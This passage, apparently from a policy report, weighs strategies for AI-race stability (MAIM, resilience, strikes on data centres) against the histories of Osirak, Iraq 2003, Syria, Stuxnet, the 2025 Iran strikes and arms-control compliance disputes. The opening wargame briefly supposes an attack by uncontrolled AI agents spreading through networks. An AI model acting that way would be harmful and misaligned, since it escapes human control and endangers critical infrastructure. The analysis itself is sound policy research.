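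Before they knew this, the players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and want to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in an international coalition. An attack by uncontrolled AI would require even closer cooperation with Beijing, to secure networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Players also said they would favour more aggressive responses if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

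Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project no matter who the saboteur would be. That may be true before an attack, but afterwards the victim has to decide whom to punish, and covert sabotage makes a mistake more likely. A country might blame its rival for an accident or for a third party's actions, and it would have less patience for an investigation if it feared a second attack.

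The exercise is suggestive at most, because Smith and colleagues drew common themes from observers' notes and changed the scenario slightly between runs, and because the attack was far more destructive than the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. Like a temporary halt, these steps gave the players time without requiring them to accuse anyone.

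### Lowering the cost of being second

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its society and AI infrastructure able to survive an attack. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, not on a standing threat to launch one.

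Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. They aim to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win it or slow it down.

In the first-strike model, resilience lowers b, which is why backups raised the trigger from 40 to 80 per cent. Defences against new weapons also lower b, since losing the race would no longer mean losing everything. Promises can lower p, the chance of an attack, but only if the other side believes them. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Delaney suggests, among other things, that the United States build a rule into its AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments,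 though he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself.

Mazarr is relatively calm about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps across different fields. No single moment would then give one country complete control, so nobody would have to decide whether to attack before it was too late. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could produce such a moment. If they are right, resilience might protect a country from sabotage but not from a rival's superintelligence.

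Resilience also creates a problem for a treaty, because measures that protect a permitted programme also protect a forbidden one. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which is what a violator would do. If both countries followed that advice, neither could easily gather the intelligence he also recommends. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret and heavily fortified race would invite panic. Backups, spare equipment and stored copies of models would be easier to reconcile with inspections, since they reduce the harm from an attack without concealing anything.

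Some scholars doubt that slowing down would help. In Perry World House's collection of commissioned papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

### The case for planning strikes on Chinese data centres

Most writers on MAIM imagine China sabotaging an American project. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, considers the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The United States is ahead, but China might make an unexpected breakthrough and approach AGI first. Stokes wants the American government to study in advance how it could respond, from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres before or after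 China had AGI.

Press reports such as Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) put the strikes in the headline, but Stokes formally proposes a milder step, a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. According to a French report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. His report also recommends opening new diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China develops it first.

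The best argument for such planning is that a president might face the choice anyway. Without preparation, officials would have to decide within days which sites mattered, whether a strike could work and how China would respond. An exercise could also persuade them that the option is worse than it looks. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres over what they might do in future.

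Planning for a conflict may also make one more likely. If Chinese officials hear that Washington is rehearsing strikes, they will probably see an attack as more likely, and in the first-strike model that alone can lead a frightened government to strike first. Washington could reduce this effect by also rehearsing restraint and negotiation.

Stokes's analysis also weakens the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If so, the United States would have time to respond in other ways, and a strike would prevent less harm. Stealing a copy of the rival's model might achieve much of the same purpose, because it would narrow the gap without destroying anything.

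Timing a strike would also be difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support threats of sabotage, regard AGI as too vague a threshold to deter anyone, and Stokes acknowledges that its arrival may be neither distinct nor observable. A strike before AGI arrived would therefore rest on a forecast, while one afterwards might be too late, because China could copy the finished model and run it elsewhere. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, running a model for its users takes about half the power a training facility needs, so the surviving sites could be smaller than the one destroyed.

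## What strikes and sabotage against suspected weapons programmes achieved and cost

Since 1981, governments have used bombing, sabotage and invasion to stop suspected weapons programmes in other countries, mostly because they thought waiting was more dangerous than acting. These attacks were preventive rather than preemptive, since none of the targets seemed about to use the weapons. The table compares five cases.

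| Case | Was the suspicion right? | Time taken to act | Delay gained | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Iraq wanted a bomb, but the reactor was a poor way to make one | Eight months from the cabinet debate | Disputed, and a larger secret programme followed | None |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | No | Five months from the main intelligence report | None, as there was nothing to delay | Years of insurgency |
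| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Yes | Six months from the photographs | Apparently permanent | None |
| Sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, about 2009–10 | The centrifuges were real, but their purpose was disputed | Years of preparation | Months | Probably cyberattacks on banks and an oil company |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | The uranium was real, but a decision to build a bomb was in doubt | Nine days for the United States to join in, after years of planning | Months to years, depending on the estimate | Missiles fired at Israel and an American base |

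### Osirak and the secret programme that followed

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq the research reactor later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the deal the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, so Israel had good reason to suspect his intentions. The evidence about what the reactor could do was much weaker. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made in a year. The Israeli estimate was 8 kg, the French 4 kg, the Iraqi 2 kg and the CIA's 1 kg. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 8 kg, so on these estimates Iraq would have needed between one and eight years of production to make enough.

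All these estimates assume that nobody would have noticed. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 separate times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

Israel tried other methods before bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, lists diplomacy, a press campaign, an explosion at the French warehouse that held the reactor core, and the killing of three scientists. None of them stopped the project. In October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin raised the possibility of a strike with his security cabinet, where the head of military intelligence and others questioned whether Iraq could build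 a bomb. Begin prevailed, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor.

Begin set the reactor's start-up as his deadline for bombing it, because a later strike could have spread radioactive material. Most estimates put an Iraqi weapon still years away, so Israel had much longer to prevent one by other means than to bomb the reactor safely.

Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back at Israel, but Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their facilities and hide the heat they gave off. Iraq also stayed in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

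Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait. Without Osirak, it had to enrich uranium, which proved slow and difficult. Reiter answers that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several design problems common to any bomb. Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on later Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack set off a weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced it onto the slower uranium route. A decade after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

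Nobody can say how many years the strike delayed Iraq's programme, since that depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. The loss of information is clearer, because foreigners could watch Iraq's main nuclear project every day before the strike and did not know where it was afterwards. Coalition bombers missed much of the programme in 1991 for that reason, and Ramberg credits the inspectors who came after the war with eliminating what remained.

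### The false alarm of 2003

American intelligence agencies were shocked in 1991 to learn how much they had missed, and many analysts resolved not to underestimate Saddam again. In October 2002 their joint assessment stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. The agencies thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, which left years to check whether they were right, though it could have one sooner if it bought the material abroad.

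UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after four years away. In less than four months they carried out more than 700 inspections. They found no banned stockpiles, but they found missiles that could fly somewhat further than the UN allowed. Iraq began to destroy them. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

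Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was less definite. Iraq had become more cooperative, but it still could not account for some of the material it had made before 1991. Blix said the remaining tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

Supporters of the invasion argued, with some merit, that only the threat of force had brought the inspectors back and that the United States could not keep a huge army in the Gulf indefinitely. But the army's presence had created a much shorter deadline than the one in the intelligence assessment. Keeping the troops there for a few more months would have been expensive and politically awkward, but far cheaper than the war.

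After the invasion, more than a thousand people in the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. The group found only some old, abandoned chemical munitions. Its final report, in 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, and had left it unclear whether he still had weapons partly to deter Iran.

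The analysts had several reports from defectors and foreign agencies, but some shared a source and others were false. The analysts also tended to read missing evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding something, so even many clean inspections could not change their minds. Saddam was evasive, but this was poor evidence of weapons because he had reasons to be evasive whether or not he had them.

About 4,500 American soldiers died in the war that followed, along with well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The invasion shows how much harm a false alarm can do when the response cannot be undone. It also made American leaders more reluctant to act on the next alarm, which was correct.

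### Syria's reactor and the value of silence

In early March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied files from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. According to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), the files included about three dozen photographs taken from inside a building in the Syrian desert. They showed a reactor much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium, with North Korean workers at the site.

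With Iraq in mind, President George W. Bush told his intelligence chiefs to check the Israeli claim and be certain of their answer. CIA officers compared the photographs with satellite images, nuclear experts at the Department of Energy examined them, and a separate CIA team looked for other explanations. That team concluded that the building was either a reactor or a fake one. But the analysts could not find other parts of a weapons programme, such as a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, therefore told Bush that the agency had only "low confidence" that Syria had such a programme.

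Both findings were reasonable, because the Americans were almost certain that the building was a reactor but unsure what else Syria was doing. An undeclared reactor broke Syria's agreement with the IAEA whatever its purpose, so the evidence was strong enough to justify an inspection or a public accusation. Bush decided that it was too weak to justify an attack on a sovereign country.

He proposed sending an envoy to demand that Syria dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, feared that Bashar al-Assad would drag out the talks until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. A warning would also have meant that Israel could no longer surprise Syria. Elliott Abrams, one of Bush's advisers, asked what would then stop Assad from putting a kindergarten next to the building.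 Nobody tried the American plan, so it remains unclear whether Assad would have given in.

Israel destroyed the reactor just after midnight on 6 September, six months after it obtained the photographs. The strike killed at least ten workers, and possibly as many as three dozen. Olmert and his colleagues spent most of those six months debating, consulting the Americans and preparing for a possible war. The defence minister, Ehud Barak, argued for waiting so that the army could get ready for Syrian retaliation.

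Syria did not retaliate. Israeli psychologists had advised that Assad might let the matter pass if nobody humiliated him in public, which Israeli officials called leaving him a "zone of denial". Israel said nothing, asked its neighbours to do the same, and chose a smaller raid over a wider one. Syria announced that its defences had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped some ammunition in the desert. Hayden's own analysts had expected Assad to go to war, and he later admitted they were wrong, according to Ynetnews. Israel confirmed the raid only in March 2018, when it released the pre-mission briefing, as Heller (2018) reported in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*. According to the briefing, the attack was not to be attributed to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war.

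The same silence helped Syria destroy the evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, Syria cleared the site within seven weeks, while the American and Israeli governments withheld what they knew for seven months. The IAEA visited once, in June 2008. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency's director general concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. He regretted that a member state had used force before giving the agency a chance to establish the facts.

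Firmer confirmation took 19 years and a change of government in Syria. Inspectors returned in August 2026, and the IAEA found that the Assad government had been building a reactor, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was nearly complete and could have made material for nuclear weapons. The inspectors also found about 73 tons of uranium metal that the Assad government had never reported, 55 tons of it in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.

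This is the most favourable case for a fast, forceful response. The evidence was sound, the target was a single building, and Syria lacked the expertise to replace it. Even so, the government enforcing the rules by force and the agency responsible for establishing the facts worked against each other. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty. If one party secretly disabled a data centre, keeping quiet about it might prevent retaliation, but the other parties could not judge whether the accusation was true.

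### Sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

Sabotage seems to offer the benefits of a strike with less risk of war. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, around 2009 and 2010. The United States and Israel almost certainly made it, although neither has officially admitted it. The saboteurs could act without warning, but the operation was otherwise slow, since preparation reportedly began several years earlier.

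After the Stuxnet cyberattack, Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but it replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Ramberg, writing for the Arms Control Association, also estimates the delay at months. He notes that the earlier sabotage of the core for Iraq's Osirak reactor would have gained years if it had worked, because France would have had to build a new core. The delay from sabotage therefore depends on how hard the damaged part is to replace. In a data centre, the hardest parts to replace would probably be the chips or large electrical equipment, since engineers can restore software from backups.

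The operation killed nobody and did not lead to open war. But the software spread to computers in other countries, where security researchers found it in 2010. Iran then invested heavily in its own cyber forces. American officials blamed Iran for attacks on US banks from late 2011 and for one in 2012 that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Many analysts saw these attacks as retaliation, though Iran had other grievances, including sanctions.

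Later sabotage had a more direct result. In April 2021 an attack cut the power at Natanz and damaged more centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, and two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, up from 20. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60. Iran might have taken this step eventually without the attack, but the attack, which was meant to slow the programme, gave its leaders an occasion to take it.

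### The strikes of June 2025 and the lost uranium

By 2025 inspectors knew quite precisely how much of this material Iran had. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate, 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It was less clear whether Iran meant to build one. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that it was not building one, while Israel said it had new evidence of work on a weapon.

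Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after a 60-day deadline that Donald Trump had set for a nuclear deal. American bombers joined in on 22 June, because only they could carry bombs heavy enough for the underground plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the war, killing about 30 people, and Iranian authorities counted around 1,000 dead in Iran. Iran answered the American attack by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, but it gave warning first and killed nobody. A ceasefire began the next day. As in Syria, the two sides found a way to stop, this time through public but limited retaliation.

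Estimates of the damage differed widely. Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months. A week later, the Pentagon said it was closer to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission said the delay was many years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again, on a smaller scale, within months.

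These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding the industry Iran had in May 2025 could take years, but making one bomb might take much less time if the uranium survived and Iran had a small hidden plant. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium.

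Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not regained access to the bombed sites, Murphy reports, and their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports the reply of Iran's ambassador to the agency, who says this blames the victim for what the attackers did.

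The delay did not bring lasting peace either. A new war broke out on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, and attacks hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Supporters of the strikes can fairly say that Iran has fewer working centrifuges than it would otherwise have had. But in gaining that delay, the attackers lost the means to tell how much time they had left. Before June 2025 they could estimate Iran's breakout time from measured quantities of uranium. Now a frightened government could believe almost any estimate, including one that seems to require another strike.

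### Data centres as targets

The war of 2026 also gave the first clear evidence of what happens when a state bombs large data centres. In early March, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and others in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Amazon confirmed the attacks. The company described structural damage, lost power, and further damage from the water used to put out fires, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

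Repairs have been slow. Six months after the attack, Amazon's Bahrain operation was still effectively offline. xAI built its first Colossus site in less time, but Amazon had to work in a region at war and may have been reluctant to rebuild there. Amazon had also given up on restoring data held only in one of its three UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centres meant to keep working if another group fails, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that this protection is limited when an attacker hits several zones in the same region.

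Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. Haranas reports that they restored backups, or copied whatever data they could still reach, and moved to Amazon's sites in other regions. An AI developer could resume a training run elsewhere from saved copies if it had enough spare chips. Bombing one site would therefore delay a country with many large data centres much less than a country with only one. It might also do more harm to the hospitals, banks and businesses that use the same buildings than to the forbidden project.

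The attacks are weak evidence about escalation, because Iran and the United States were already at war. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted Amazon for supporting the American military. Other governments could use that argument against almost any large cloud company, since many have military customers.

The UAE is already considering underground data centres for protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would make sense for a country that has just been bombed, but would be harder for satellites to find and for inspectors to assess. Iraq reacted to the bombing of Osirak in much the same way.

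### Why the record is a poor guide to the United States and China

There are very few cases, and governments chose them because they looked feasible. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer counted only three targeted attacks on nuclear facilities up to 2011, apart from those in wider wars and covert operations: Osirak, Syria, and the wartime sabotage of a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany. She notes that states have tended to attack early programmes rather than rivals close to a bomb. Not all the targets were clear violators. Many of the programmes Fuhrmann studies in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection.

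The attacks that governments considered and rejected are as informative as the ones they carried out. The United States has considered attacking both China's nuclear programme, during the Cold War, and North Korea's, but attacked neither. General Gary Luck, quoted by Reiter, warned that if the Americans copied the Osirak raid in North Korea, the North Koreans "will be coming south". Israel faced no retaliation in 1981 or 2007 partly because it picked opponents that were weak or busy elsewhere, so we can't infer from those two raids that China or the United States would also hold back.

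Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A country with little expertise may give up, as Syria apparently did. One that is partway to a bomb may slow down but become more determined, and one that has mastered the technology can rebuild and may decide it needs the weapon after all. This hypothesis rests on a handful of cases, though Iran's behaviour since 2011 is broadly consistent with it. By this reasoning, the United States and China would be among the worst targets, because both have thousands of skilled researchers and many data centres.

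A short delay could nevertheless matter more in AI than in the nuclear cases. A few months made little difference to an Iranian programme that had lasted for decades. In Gan's model, the trailing country needs only about six to twelve months to catch up, so a three-month delay could decide who is ahead. The attacker would still need a plan for using those three months. If the victim spent them moving its chips to hidden sites and expelling inspectors, the next violation would be harder to detect and leave less time for a response.

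## How long arms control compliance disputes took

Most governments that suspected a violation complained, asked for inspections, negotiated and sometimes imposed sanctions rather than attacking. The table shows how long this took in five disputes, counted in calendar months from the first sign that officials noticed. The violations began earlier, in some cases years earlier.

| Dispute | First sign to public accusation | Accusation to finding or admission | Finding to remedy | Total |
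|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | 6 months (July 1983 to January 1984) | 5 years 9 months (to October 1989) | 7 months (to May 1990) | 6 years 10 months |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | About 3 years (2011 to July 2014) | 4 years 5 months (to December 2018) | 8 months (to August 2019) | About 8 years |
| North Korea's plutonium | 7 months (July 1992 to February 1993) | 2 months (to April 1993) | 1 year 6 months (to October 1994) | 2 years 3 months |
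| Iran's secret enrichment | None (August 2002) | 3 years 1 month (to September 2005) | 9 years 10 months (to July 2015) | 12 years 11 months |
| Iran's breach of the 2015 deal | 6 months (July 2019 to January 2020) | None, as Iran had announced the breach | 5 years 8 months (to September 2025) | 6 years 2 months |

The term "remedy" applies only loosely to some of these outcomes. Only the Soviet Union fully undid what it had done. North Korea froze its plutonium production without explaining its past, Iran accepted limits in 2015 and faced renewed sanctions in 2025, and the missile dispute ended with the loss of the treaty. Russia has never admitted the missile violation, so the table uses the date when America's allies endorsed the accusation.

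### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. It required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, facing outwards, because a large radar inland could also guide defensive missiles. In July 1983 an American satellite found a large radar in central Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

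The treaty allowed a large radar anywhere if its purpose was to track objects in space, and Soviet diplomats said this one's was. In a report to Congress, President Reagan called the radar "almost certainly" a violation (Reagan Library, 1984). By December 1985 his administration had dropped the words "almost certainly".

Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, uses the memoirs of two former Soviet experts to explain the Soviet decision in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A lawful site in the far north would have had harsh weather and no infrastructure, so the defence ministry chose a cheaper one inland and prepared a cover story that the radar was for space tracking. Soviet officials conceded in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar broke the treaty.

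The public admission took almost three more years. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington rejected such compromises and insisted on the radar's complete destruction. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face" for both sides.

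Mikhail Gorbachev conceded because he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons, and the Americans would not conclude one while the radar stood. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989. Demolition had only just begun in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It allowed either side to test a missile in this range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia used this rule. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile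 launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a banned missile, though each test could have been lawful on its own.

Accounts differ on when the United States first saw signs of a Russian violation. Press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* put the first concerns in 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible, told a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *One Year Later* (2016) that there was no indication of a violation before 2011. If the press reports are right, the dispute lasted eleven years instead of eight. Kristensen's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) suggested that the finding may have been slow because analysts disagreed about the missile's range or because the test that revealed the violation came late.

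Gottemoeller raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013, and the United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014 without publishing its evidence or naming the missile. Coats says that Russia denied everything, made accusations of its own and kept asking for details that would show how the Americans had found out. Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until Washington published its name in late 2017. It then claimed that the missile's range was less than 480 km.

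Jon Wolfsthal, a former Obama official, told Congress in March 2017 that he respected the intelligence agencies' reasons for secrecy but thought they should release more of their evidence. He said the evidence was compelling and would put pressure on Moscow (Wolfsthal 2017, *After Deployment*). The agencies did not give a detailed public account until November 2018.

The treaty's dispute commission first met about the missile in November 2016, more than two years after the accusation. Russia reportedly deployed the missile the next month. The commission could not order an inspection, and the treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001. America's allies were also slow to back the accusation. According to NATO (2019), they declared in July 2018 that Russia appeared to be in violation and supported the American finding that December.

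In January 2019 Russia offered to put the missile on display. American officials replied that they could not judge its range by looking at it and demanded that Russia destroy it. The treaty ended that August.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and by July the results did not fit this account. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium and the waste did not match each other or the declared history of the fuel. North Korea might have had grams or kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

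Inspectors could probably have found the answer at two suspected waste sites. They briefly visited one in September and saw a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it had another floor below ground. The United States supplied satellite images of the sites, which North Korea had disguised with trees and other camouflage, according to a United Nations document. North Korea refused further access because the sites were military and the agency had used information from another country.

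On 9 February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a *special inspection* in North Korea, which would give it access beyond its routine visits. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance, only nine months after the first odd results.

The agency could act this quickly partly because it had its own samples and a board that could vote. The board also based its finding on the refusal of access, so it did not have to prove that hidden plutonium existed. But the finding did not get inspectors into the building. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor, which destroyed much of the evidence about past production, and later that year it agreed to a freeze. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

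### Iran's two disputes

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2003 the IAEA had documented about 18 years of undeclared nuclear work. A formal finding of non-compliance would have sent the case to the UN Security Council while Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a suspension of enrichment. The IAEA's board therefore delayed the finding until September 2005, when the negotiations were failing.

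The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006. Iran kept installing centrifuges, and the total rose from fewer than 200 in 2003 to about 19,000 in 2013. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. In July 2019 Iran announced that it had exceeded its permitted stock of enriched uranium, and the IAEA confirmed this the same day. Nobody disputed the facts. Britain, France and Germany could have brought back UN sanctions, but they feared this would destroy what remained of the deal, and they waited until August 2025 to start the process.

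### What caused the delays

| Dispute | Time spent establishing the facts | What took longest |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 6 months | Reluctance to endanger arms control, and Soviet reluctance to lose face |
| 9M729 | About 3 years | Reluctance to lose the treaty, with secrecy about sources close behind |
| North Korea | 9 months | Weak procedures, as inspectors could not force entry |
| Iran's secret enrichment | 1 year 3 months | Weak procedures, as the Security Council could order Iran to stop but could not make it |
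| Iran's breach of the deal | None | Reluctance to lose the deal |

Several causes operated at once, so these attributions are partly a matter of judgement. Still, establishing the facts took about 66 of the five disputes' 435 months, or 15 per cent. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and the main obstacles to acting on its results seem to be political too. In 1988, five years after finding the radar, American officials were still studying "appropriate and proportionate responses" to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

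Better monitoring could also shorten some of the political delay if governments could show the results to others. Secrecy about the 9M729 missile let Russia deny its existence for more than three years after the accusation. The Diplomat (2018) points out that the violation was also less straightforward than some accounts had assumed, which may partly explain why Washington had not released any damning evidence. Chip counts or power readings from jointly operated equipment would be easier to publish than a spy's report.

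Ambiguous treaty text caused less delay than its critics might expect, but it gave both the Soviet and Russian governments a cover story. The exemptions for space-tracking radars and for fixed-launcher tests each had a legitimate purpose. An AI treaty that allowed large training runs for safety research would give violators a similar excuse, and inspectors would have to judge the purpose of a run as well as its size.

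Accusing sooner raises the risk of a false accusation. Reagan's 1984 report covered seven issues and graded its confidence in each, from definite violations to likely ones. It was right about the radar. It also judged that the Soviet Union had likely exceeded a limit on underground nuclear tests, but in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the seismic data consistent with compliance. The report's charge on biological weapons was partly right. Boris Yeltsin later admitted to a secret weapons programme, but scientists found that the "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, supposedly a toxin, was probably bee droppings.

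The weakness of the toxin case made later accusations harder. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) writes that the case led many American allies to doubt Washington's handling of evidence. He adds that some allies may also have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

### Iklé's question about what follows detection

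Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, anticipated much of this. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", he argued that even a very good inspection system will not deter a government that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response to a violation. He had made the same case in a RAND paper, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960).

According to Roberts, Iklé considered two kinds of military response to a violation. A *restorative* response, such as resuming the banned activity, puts the injured country in the position it would have been in without the agreement. A *punitive* response leaves the violator worse off than it would have been without the agreement. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent because the violator gains if nobody responds in time and loses nothing if somebody does.

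In Avenhaus's inspection game, inspectors had to detect more than half of violations to deter a state whose gain and penalty were equal. By Iklé's argument, governments must also act in time. If monitors detect 90 per cent of violations and governments respond in time to a third of those, a violator is penalised only 30 per cent of the time, and the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the gain to deter it. At that response rate, even perfect detection would raise the chance of a penalty to only 33 per cent.

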